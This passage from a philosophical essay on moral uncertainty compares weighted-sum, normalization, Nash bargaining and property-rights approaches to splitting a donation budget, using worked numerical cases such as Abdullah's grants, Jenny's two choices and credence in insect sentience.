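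Normalization deals with this by rescaling each view before adding. The earlier examples gave every view the same range. An agent can instead give every view the same variance, a measure of how far its values typically lie from their average, by dividing each view's values by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance).

Normalizing moral views to equal variances instead of equal ranges can reverse a decision. Suppose the donor must fund one of ten charities and has 60% credence in the poverty view and 40% in the animal view. On the poverty view, five charities are worth 1 and the rest 0. On the animal view, one of the other five is worth 1 and the rest 0. Both views already have a range of 1, so with equal ranges a poverty charity wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Equalizing variances means dividing each view's values by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for the poverty view and 0.3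 for the animal view. A poverty charity then scores 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and the animal charity wins with 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33. Equal variances give the animal view relatively more influence because it favors only one charity, while the poverty view favors five.

*Statistical normalization methods* argues that equal variance is the best way to give every theory an "equal say". *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, is more tentative and says that the search for a principled method failed in a certain sense.

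Normalization resembles the geometric rule in that multiplying a view's scale by a million doesn't change the recommendation, and the result can depend on the menu. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* classifies Nash's bargaining solution as a "collective normalisation". This fits because the weights implied by the plan with the largest product amount to measuring each view from its zero point, dividing its scale by the satisfaction it gets from the chosen option, and then weighting by credence. Equal ranges make each view's best option worth 1 more than its worst, whereas the geometric rule makes the chosen option worth 1 to every view, and finding that option requires all the views together.

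Normalization doesn't produce a split by itself. With linear returns and equal ranges, the donor still gives everything to poverty relief. Normalization does remove one weakness of the diminishing-returns explanation, its reliance on a common scale that the donor may not have. With logarithmic returns, the range is infinite, because an unfunded cause is infinitely bad. But if every division of the budget counts equally, the variance is finite and the same for both views. Equalizing the variances gives a 60/40 split, whatever the original scale of either view.

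Rescaling separately for each decision brings back the sequential loss. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) describes someone with even credences in two theories who is about to read an argument for one of them. Suppose the argument will raise their credence in that theory to 60%. They will then choose between an option worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both.

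On the original scales, the less credible theory has three times as much at stake. But when there are only two options, giving the theories equal ranges or equal variances makes their stakes equal. The person therefore follows the theory with 60% credence and takes the uneven option whichever theory the argument supports. If a given theory is correct, the argument has a 60% chance of supporting it, so the person's plan has an expected value on that theory of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always taking the other option would be worth 4 on either theory.

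Gustafsson uses the case to argue against the rule of following one's favourite theory, and says the problem extends to variance normalization and other methods that avoid comparing theories. Adding the theories' values protects a donor from this problem only if the donor sets the scales once and keeps them for every choice. Maximizing a sum with fixed scales never leads to a plan that is worse on every theory than another available plan.

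### Giving each view its own money

A more direct way to get a proportional split is to divide the money among the moral views at the start. Lloyd's property rights theory, which the Happier Lives Institute published as a working paper in 2022, treats each moral view as the owner of a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that view. Plant's internal bargaining, from the same year, starts from the same division. Lloyd and Plant, with Kaczmarek, developed the idea into Moral Marketplace Theory, published in 2025.

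In the newest version, each owner may spend its share as its view recommends. Owners may also make a deal if everyone in it would do better than by acting alone. If several deals are possible, the theory selects the one with the largest Nash product, with equal exponents and with what the owners would do without a deal as the zero point. Each of the donor's two views gives weight only to its own cause, so they have nothing to trade and the split is 60/40.

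The table shows the share that poverty relief gets on each approach. For the geometric rule, an unfunded cause is at the zero point.

| Returns on the poverty / animal view | Weighted sum | Geometric rule | Property rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear / linear | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Square root / square root | 69% | 60% | 60% |
| Logarithmic / logarithmic | 60% | undefined | 60% |
| Square root / linear | 56% | 43% | 60% |

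The last column never changes because proportionality is a premise of the property rights approach. Anyone who doubts that a credence entitles a view to a share of the money therefore has no reason to treat this as evidence for the approach.

Trade makes the approach less rigid than a fixed split. Lloyd describes Kathleen, who must decide how to spend her working life and her wealth. One of her views holds that the world most needs research on climate change, while the other holds that it most needs donations to global health. Both views can do better by trading than by using their shares of her time and money separately. The global health view can sell some of its working hours to the climate view for money. Kathleen then spends more of her career on climate research than her credence in the climate view alone would suggest, and gives all her donations to global health.

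Deals can also produce a compromise. In another of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, a flood threatens giraffes in one mineshaft and canaries in another, and someone is evenly divided between two views. On Peter Singer's view, each animal counts equally, while on Shelly Kagan's, a canary's life is worth a quarter of a giraffe's. Trying to block both shafts would kill every animal.

| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
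|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Since the decision can't be divided, a lottery gives each owner an even chance of making it. Without a deal, the expected value is 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Agreeing to block neither shaft is better on both views and has the largest Nash product. If the values were added with equal weights, blocking the canaries' shaft would score 12.5 and blocking neither 12. But if each scale is first set to run from 0 to 1, blocking neither scores 0.8 and blocking either shaft scores 0.75, so normalization leads to the same compromise as bargaining.

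Property rights also limit how much a demanding theory can require. George has saved a few thousand dollars for a car and could save a child's life with the money. He is confident in a commonsense view that permits either choice, but he has some credence in Singer's view, which requires him to give. Under the weighted sum, even a small credence in Singer's view means that George should give, because no view counts against giving. In the marketplace, he can still spend the commonsense view's share on the car. Plant estimates that someone with 10% credence in Singer's view would give away about 10% of their money, or perhaps a little more.

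This will appeal to people who find the weighted sum too demanding. But if the commonsense view is indifferent between the two uses of the money, buying the car is worse on one view and better on none, so permitting it violates the fuller version of ex ante Pareto. Defenders of the geometric rule gave up independence to keep that principle.

It is harder to say whether the property rights approach respects independence. Each owner can satisfy the axiom, but the approach doesn't rank splits and lotteries for the agent as a whole, so there is no overall ranking to apply the axiom to. When the donor's returns are linear, neither owner gains by exchanging the split for the urn, so they keep the split, though they wouldn't object to the urn.

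If the donor must fund a single cause, and the owners hold lottery tickets and can't agree on a deal, the donor draws lots. With even credences, this looks like the preference for a coin toss that independence forbids. Kaczmarek and colleagues also offer a version without randomization, in which the agent does whatever the lottery would be most likely to select. On this version, a donor with 60% credence in the poverty view funds poverty relief, and the bystander in the trolley case doesn't push the man.

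That version avoids the coin toss but can lead to Gustafsson's loss. When one option is worth 5 on one theory and 1 on the other, and the alternative is worth 4 on both, the owners have opposite preferences and can't make a deal. The agent does what the owner with the 60% ticket wants, and the plan is again worth 3.4 on each theory instead of 4. The owners could prevent this by signing a contract before the new argument arrives. Lloyd's theory allows contracts about the future, and in Plant's the views bargain over time. But the agent then has to honour a deal that one of the views favours breaking, which is the problem resolute choice faces.

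### Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's verdict

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare the geometric rule mainly with a weighted sum that uses normalization, and they find little difference between the two on several points. Neither needs a prior common scale, and both tend to favour options that are, on every view, nearly as good as the best one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt aren't sure whether the geometric rule's greater resistance to fanaticism is a merit.

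In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt identify two faults in the geometric rule that the weighted sum avoids. The geometric rule is indifferent between real splits and lotteries, and its advice can change when the agent considers several choices together. On these grounds they tentatively conclude against bargaining, and they name fanaticism as the most plausible reason to resist that conclusion. The Global Priorities Institute's page for their working paper, numbered as a 2023 paper, still states a conclusion in favor of the weighted sum.

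In their 2024 article, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude, as Kaczmarek and colleagues quote them, that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior. This more cautious verdict seems right on the coin test. The test shows that the geometric rule doesn't capture a liking for real splits, but with linear returns the weighted sum doesn't either.

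## How the verdict depends on the zero point and on which choices are bundled

The geometric rule needs a zero point on each view's scale and a decision about which choices to treat as one. Both have seemed trivial so far. In the donor's case, zero has meant that a view's favoured cause gets nothing, and the only choice has been how to allocate the $10,000. Moving the zero or adding a second choice can change where the money goes, even if the donor's credences and values stay the same.

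### Where to put the zero

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several places for it:

- each view's worst available option
- each view's worst undominated option (an option is dominated if another is at least as good on every view and better on at least one)
- what each view expects from a credence-weighted lottery, in which the winning view picks the option
- what would happen if the agent did nothing, or did whatever is best apart from morality

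Since there is no fact about what moral views would get if they failed to agree, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would pick whichever zero point makes the rule's advice satisfactory. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that this leaves the zero point as a free variable. They take their own zero point, where each view spends its share of the money without making a deal, from the comparison with a market.

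All of these zero points lead the donor to a 60/40 split. For each view, the worst case is that its cause gets no funding, which is also what happens if the donor does nothing. The lottery is worth 0.6 to one view and 0.4 to the other, the same as the 60/40 split, so any other division would give one view less than the lottery does.

The candidate zero points give different splits when value isn't linear in money. In the square-root case from Lloyd's Happier Lives Institute paper, global health gets 43% of the budget if zero is each view's worst outcome, about 50% if zero is the lottery, and 60% with Kaczmarek and colleagues' zero. When zero is the lottery, splits that give global health less than 36% or more than 60% are ineligible because they are worse than the lottery on one of the views. The lower limit is 36% because, on the health view, a 60% chance of the whole budget is only as good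 as 36% of the money for certain.

Greaves raises the further difficulty that the rule gives almost no guidance if the agent has any credence in a view on which all outcomes are equally good. If the available options set the zero point, satisfaction on that view is zero whatever the agent does, so every product is zero. A weighted sum avoids this problem because an indifferent view adds the same number to every option's total. The donor could leave indifferent views out of the product, but then even the slightest preference would take a view from counting for nothing to counting in proportion to its full credence.

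Lowering a view's zero generally reduces its influence. Suppose the donor's menu also includes a fund that would undo $10,000 worth of poverty relief and do nothing for animals. If zero is the worst available option, satisfaction on the poverty view becomes x + 1, and the product (x + 1)^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4 peaks at x = 0.2. Neither view favours the fund, but adding it to the menu cuts poverty relief from $6,000 to $2,000. Giving nothing to the poor now scores 1 instead of 0 on the poverty view, so each extra dollar raises that score by a smaller proportion.

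### A grant that nobody would fund

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who receives four applications. Suppose he has equal credence in two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

| Application | All-species view | Humans-only view |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
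| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The disease project mostly helps humans but harms some animals. The rat experiment isn't a serious contender, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think Abdullah should choose as if nobody had submitted it.

Whether he does so depends on the zero point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't multiply their figures together, so the products in the next table are new calculations. They set each view's zero at its worst available option. The last row replaces the rat experiment with an invented project that helps animals but leaves people much worse off.

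| Extra application | Zero point | Cash transfers | Leaflets | Disease project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 0 | 0 | 0 | **45** |
| Rat experiment (−50, 0) | −50, 0 | **600** | 0 | 585 |
| Invented project (10, −20) | 10, −20 | 0 | **200** | 145 |

Each of the three serious applications can win, depending on what Abdullah turns down. Allowing lotteries between applications doesn't change any of these results.

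The rat experiment is terrible for animals, yet adding it as an option makes Abdullah choose cash transfers over the disease project, which the all-species view ranks higher. With that view's zero at −50, switching from cash transfers to the disease project raises its satisfaction from 60 to 65, a gain of about 8%, but lowers the other view's satisfaction from 10 to 9, a loss of 10%. Without the rat experiment, the switch would have raised the all-species view's satisfaction from 0 to 5.

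Whoever writes the menu can therefore influence Abdullah's choice. An applicant who wants money for cash transfers can arrange for someone to submit a sufficiently cruel experiment, and the rule's recommendation is the same even if Abdullah knows about the trick. Nash's condition that removing unchosen deals leaves the choice unchanged doesn't protect him, because it applies only when the zero point is fixed.

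Steering isn't a money pump, since Abdullah pays nothing, but it supports the charge that others can take advantage of an agent who follows the rule. Rejecting independence as the wrong test doesn't answer this charge, because the problem arises from the moving zero point and would occur even without chance events. Someone who keeps to a plan can avoid being steered only by fixing the zero point before the applications arrive.

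The weighted sum has the same weakness if it rescales each view's scores to fit the available options. When each view's scores are given the same range, the disease project first wins by 1.4 to 1, but cash transfers win by 1.86 to 1.83 once the rat experiment is added. With the table's fixed scales, the disease project totals 24 and cash transfers total 20, and adding another application cannot change those totals.

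### Ignoring dominated options

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest using only undominated options to set the zero, or the range of each scale, which remedies the problem for both rules. Cash transfers dominate the rat experiment, so the experiment no longer affects the zero, and the disease project wins with a product of 45.

This protection is easy to get around, however. Suppose the migraine research would help people very slightly more than cash transfers, so that the humans-only view rates it at 10.1 instead of 0. The research is then the best option on that view, so nothing dominates it. The worst undominated option on the all-species view is now worth −50, and cash transfers win again by 600 to 585. The schemer needs a cruel project that is also very good for people. Such a project is harder to find, but it could well exist.

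Using the credence-weighted lottery as the zero point leaves the same gap. The original rat experiment then makes no difference, because neither view would pick it, and Abdullah's best choice is a lottery with a 78% chance of the disease project and a 22% chance of the leaflets. But if the research is worth 10.1 to people, the humans-only view would pick it, and the zero drops to −15 on the all-species view. Cash transfers then have the largest product.

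Setting the zero point at what happens if Abdullah does nothing would stop all of this. If doing nothing is worth 0 on both views, the disease project beats cash transfers by 135 to 100 whatever other options arrive. But doing nothing is sometimes the best option on one view, and then every alternative is below that view's zero and so ineligible. A bystander with 99% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley would have to do nothing, because the other view forbids pushing.

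Setting the zero at whatever is best apart from morality can be just as bad. For the person who slightly prefers the taste of meat, the zero is then eating it, and refraining is slightly worse than that on the view that eating meat is fine. This view rules out refraining even though it has only 1% credence and almost nothing at stake, so the person must eat meat despite having 99% credence that doing so is as bad as cannibalism.

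### Insects and small credences

The zero point also determines how well the geometric rule resists views with low credence but high stakes. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's cases, Heiyau is almost sure that insects aren't sentient, but there are about 10^19 of them alive at any time, or more than a billion for each person. She therefore devotes almost all her time, money and energy to a project she thinks is almost certainly worthless.

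Suppose a donor has 1% credence in a view on which insects matter and 99% in one on which they don't. Spending her whole budget on insects is worth a million on the first view, and spending it all on other causes is worth 1 on the second. Each view assigns no value to the other use of the money, and value is linear in spending. The credence-weighted sum is then 10,000 if insects get everything and 0.99 if they get nothing, so maximizing it means giving them everything. If each view's worst option is set to zero, the geometric rule gives them 1% of the budget, however high the stakes are.

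Suppose the 99% view's zero lies k units below its worst option. If insects get a share y, the satisfactions are 1 − y + k on the 99% view and a million times y on the other. The product peaks at y = 0.01 × (1 + k), up to a limit of 1.

| Distance of the 99% view's zero below its worst option | Share for insects |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 49 | 50% |
| 99 or more | 100% |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a general condition for the unlikely view to get everything. Write u₁ for value on the 99% view and u₂ for value on the insect view, with d₁ and d₂ as their zeros. Let a₁ be spending everything on other causes and a₂ spending everything on insects. The rule selects a₂, even if it could choose a mixture, when

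p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − d₁)] × [(u₂(a₂) − d₂) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))].

If the 99% view's zero lies 1,000 units below its worst option, the first fraction is 1/1,000. The second is 1, because the insect view's zero is still its worst option. The credence ratio of 1/99 is greater than 1/1,000, so insects get the whole budget even though the insect view has only 1% credence.

A high zero for the insect view can also raise the share that goes to insects. Suppose Heiyau inherits a foundation that spends half its budget on insects, and she treats that as the outcome if she does nothing. The insect view's zero is then half the budget, so any smaller share for insects is ineligible. If the other view's zero is its worst option, the rule gives insects 50.5% of the budget.

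Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it's unclear whether their condition holds in the real cases people worry about. They add that the result is unsurprising given bargaining theory, because the more likely view has a weak bargaining position, but that this explanation won't reassure anyone who dislikes fanaticism.

### Whether resisting high stakes is a merit

Some people think a good theory should let small probabilities of huge stakes decide its verdict. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite Beckstead's argument that any theory that avoids fanaticism must be timid, meaning that it will sometimes refuse a tiny reduction in the chance of a payoff, however much larger the payoff becomes.

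Plant thinks moral uncertainty is different, and compares two choices. In the first, a person can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. In the second, the person can save one life or convert someone to a religion that has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. According to the religion, a conversion is worth as much as saving a billion lives. A weighted sum gives the long shot a value of 1,000 lives in both cases. Plant finds the long shot reasonable in the first case but a mistake in the second, where the payoff probably has no value.

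The geometric rule can draw this distinction, since it treats chance and moral doubt differently. But Heiyau's case shows how much then depends on classifying the doubt correctly. Suppose Heiyau is certain that all suffering matters equally and has 1% credence that insects can suffer. If she treats insect sentience as a question of fact, as it seems to be, she has only one moral view. Its expected value is highest if insects get everything, so the geometric rule gives them the whole budget. If she instead treats the 1% as credence in a separate moral view, they can get as little as 1%.

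People who think independence is the wrong test can cite resistance to high stakes as a reason that doesn't rely on fairness, but they have to defend a zero point that produces this resistance. If each view's share of the money simply goes to what that view favors, insects get 1% without any argument about where the zero is. The 1% result is therefore at least as good a reason to think that proportional splits don't require violating independence. Plant concludes from such shares that a donor with a little credence that the far future matters most should spend a little on it, whereas the weighted sum could require spending everything on it.

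### Jenny's two choices

How choices are bundled also causes problems, even when everyone agrees on the zero point. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping local homeless people. She splits her credence equally between utilitarianism and a common-sense view. The first number in each pair is the value on the utilitarian view.

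| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

On the utilitarian view, the donation matters 19 times as much as the choice about killing, while on the common-sense view it is the other way round.

Suppose Jenny settles the two questions separately, with zero set at each view's worst option. Each choice has two options and the views disagree about both, so under the geometric rule she should toss a fair coin each time. The four combinations are equally likely, and the expected value is 0 on each view. If she settles both questions together, she lets two die and reduces extinction risk, which has a value of 9 on each view.

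The weighted sum with equal weights reaches 9 on each view either way. In the choice about killing, letting two die lowers the utilitarian score by 1 and raises the common-sense score by 19. In the donation choice, reducing extinction risk raises the utilitarian score by 19 and lowers the common-sense score by 1. She can add up the scores for each choice without considering the other choice.

This requires scales that stay fixed between choices. If Jenny rescaled both views to run from 0 to 1 in each choice, the options would tie both times, and she could end up killing one person and helping the homeless, a combination worth −9 on both views. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt write that the weighted sum has no direct counterpart of Jenny's problem, but Kaczmarek and colleagues note that versions that normalize do have one.

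Jenny's loss has the same cause as the sequential loss of the donor who turned down both uneven grants. The geometric rule uses a different exchange rate between the views in each choice. When Jenny tosses a coin about killing, satisfaction is 0.5 on the utilitarian view and 9.5 on the common-sense view, so a unit on the utilitarian view counts 19 times as much as a unit on the common-sense view. When she tosses a coin about the donation, the ratio is reversed. On each view, she gives up something of high value to gain something of little value.

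Jenny loses in this way without a trader or any surprising news. She could know about both choices from the start and make them on the same afternoon. Her case supports the view that breaking independence is dangerous better than a story about a fee does, because it doesn't require anyone to exploit her. It is also a problem for those who defend the geometric rule as fair to each view, since both views lose.

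*Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* (Hänni and Popper 2023) gives a similar example with even credences and zeros at (0, 0). The first choice is between options worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second is between options worth (2, 0) and (0, 1). The geometric rule recommends a fair lottery each time. The first lottery maximizes a weighted sum only if the views have equal weights, while the second does so only if the second view has twice the weight of the first. Together, the lotteries have an expected value of 1.5 for the first view and 1 for the second. Letting the second view decide the first choice and the first view decide the second choice would raise the first view's total to 2 and leave the second view's at 1.

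Hänni and Popper conclude that the rule is rational for a single decision but not for several, because it violates independence. They require decisions to "hang together", meaning that the same weights must fit all of them.

An older theorem makes the same connection for societies. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) proved that a method of choice must maximize a weighted sum if it never passes up a gain to everyone and satisfies a condition called linearity. Linearity means, roughly, that agreeing before learning which of two problems one faces gives the same expected result as waiting to find out. Facing both problems gives everyone twice what they would expect from a fair coin toss between them, so the condition bears on Jenny's case too. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) completes the result for two people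 by showing that the qualifying methods maximize a weighted sum and break ties in an egalitarian way. These methods can therefore choose a split only when the options tie.

### A zero fixed for every decision

An agent could choose one zero and keep it for life. Kaneko and Nakamura's ranking works like this, with zero at one of the worst states imaginable. A fixed zero must lie low on every scale, because options below it are ineligible, and a high zero would sometimes rule out every option. With the zero fixed, adding a cruel experiment to the menu has no effect.

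A fixed zero can also help Jenny. Suppose each view's zero is two units below its worst option in each choice. Killing one person then scores 3 × 2 = 6, letting two die scores 2 × 21 = 42, and no lottery between them scores higher, so she lets the two die. By the same arithmetic, she gives the money to reducing extinction risk. Each view therefore gets 9, even though she makes the choices separately.

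Lowering the zeros moves the split away from proportional. If both of the donor's zeros lie k budgets below the point where a cause gets nothing, the product is highest when poverty relief's share is x = 0.6 + 0.2k. With k = 1, poverty relief gets 80% of the money, and with k = 2 it gets everything. A zero low enough for the largest decisions in someone's life will be far more than two budgets below the options in a decision about $10,000.

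The same thing happens if the donor measures satisfaction relative to a world where nobody funds either cause. If other people already give $50 million to each, the product is largest when all of the $10,000 goes to poverty relief, as the weighted sum was when returns were logarithmic.

When the zeros are far away, a single choice hardly changes either view's satisfaction, so the weights implied by the product stay nearly constant from one choice to the next, and the geometric rule behaves almost exactly like a weighted sum. The zeros also supply the common scale that the rule was supposed to do without, because a view has more influence when the stakes are large relative to the distance to its zero. Suppose both of Heiyau's zeros are far away, with each distance measured in units of what the decision is worth on that view. Insects then get everything if the 99% view's zero is more than about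 99 times as far away as the insect view's, and almost nothing otherwise.

This favours people who want to keep independence, because protecting the geometric rule from steering brings it closer to the rule they already recommend. It also weakens the case that the geometric rule resists fanaticism, because the distances to the zeros now have the influence that the sizes of the stakes had before.

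### One plan for all choices

The other remedy for Jenny's problem is to bundle all her choices into one plan. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard the largest possible bundle as the most fundamental description of a decision, but as completely impractical because nobody can plan a whole life for every contingency. They therefore think a usable theory has to give much the same answers when someone considers only part of the problem. The geometric rule fails this test in Jenny's case, and they see no non-arbitrary way to choose a smaller bundle.

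Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a rule for which choices to bundle, which they call decisionism. On this view, an agent's options are the plans the agent can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both her questions at once, so she must let two die and reduce extinction risk. No human can decide on a complete plan for the rest of a long life, so the bundle stays manageable.

This gives the right answer for Jenny as described, but it makes the right choice depend on how many questions a person can consider at once. Someone with the same credences and values who could consider only one question at a time would have to toss the coins. It also can't help if Jenny hears about the donation only after settling the question about killing.

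Even if Jenny can decide both questions at once, she still has to carry out the decision. Once she has let two people die, only the donation is left, and if she applies the rule again to that choice alone, it requires a coin toss. She would then have followed the common-sense view on killing and still given it an even chance of determining where the money goes. Decisionism therefore requires resolute choice, which means keeping to a plan once it is made, and defenders of resolute choice can cite Jenny's case in support.

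*Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions* compares people bargaining over several issues at once with people settling them one by one, when nobody carries out any agreement until all the issues are resolved. It proves that Nash's solution is the only one that gives the same result both ways while meeting four other conditions, including efficiency and symmetry. So Jenny can take her questions in any order, provided she doesn't act on the first answer until she has considered the second.

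Plant doesn't think the difficulty of large bundles counts against bargaining in principle. In his example, a student has 40% credence that reducing existential risk is the priority and 60% that poverty is. The student must choose a career in AI safety or international development and decide where to donate. Splitting a career between two fields rarely works, so a bargain might assign the career to one cause and more of the donations to the other. Plant adds that planning a life is already complicated for someone with no moral doubts. That is true, but it doesn't answer Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's comparison, because a person who adds values on fixed scales can safely settle unrelated questions one at a time.

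The proportional split also depends on which gifts are bundled and, as with any plan, on the starting date. If a donor gave all of last year's $10,000 to poverty relief and bundles the two years, the totals should be $12,000 to poverty relief and $8,000 to animals. The donor would therefore give $2,000 to poverty relief and $8,000 to animals this year.

Adding a different kind of choice can end the split. Suppose the donor must also decide whether to stop eating meat. On the animal view, stopping is worth 1, as much as giving the whole budget to animals. On the poverty view, it is a nuisance worth −0.1. If zero is set at each view's worst combination of choices, the best plan is to stop eating meat and give all $10,000 to poverty relief, which is worth 1 on both views. Stopping but keeping the 60/40 split would be worth 0.6 on the poverty view and 1.4 on the animal view, for a score of about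 0.84 instead of 1.

Kaczmarek and colleagues' case for proportional giving assumes that both theories treat the donation as high-stakes compared with the agent's other choices. Once the plan includes diet, the donor's animal view no longer treats the donation that way, and the money goes where the poverty view recommends. A donor who adds satisfactions, weighted by credence and without rescaling, reaches the same plan and can give up meat without knowing that there will be $10,000 to donate.
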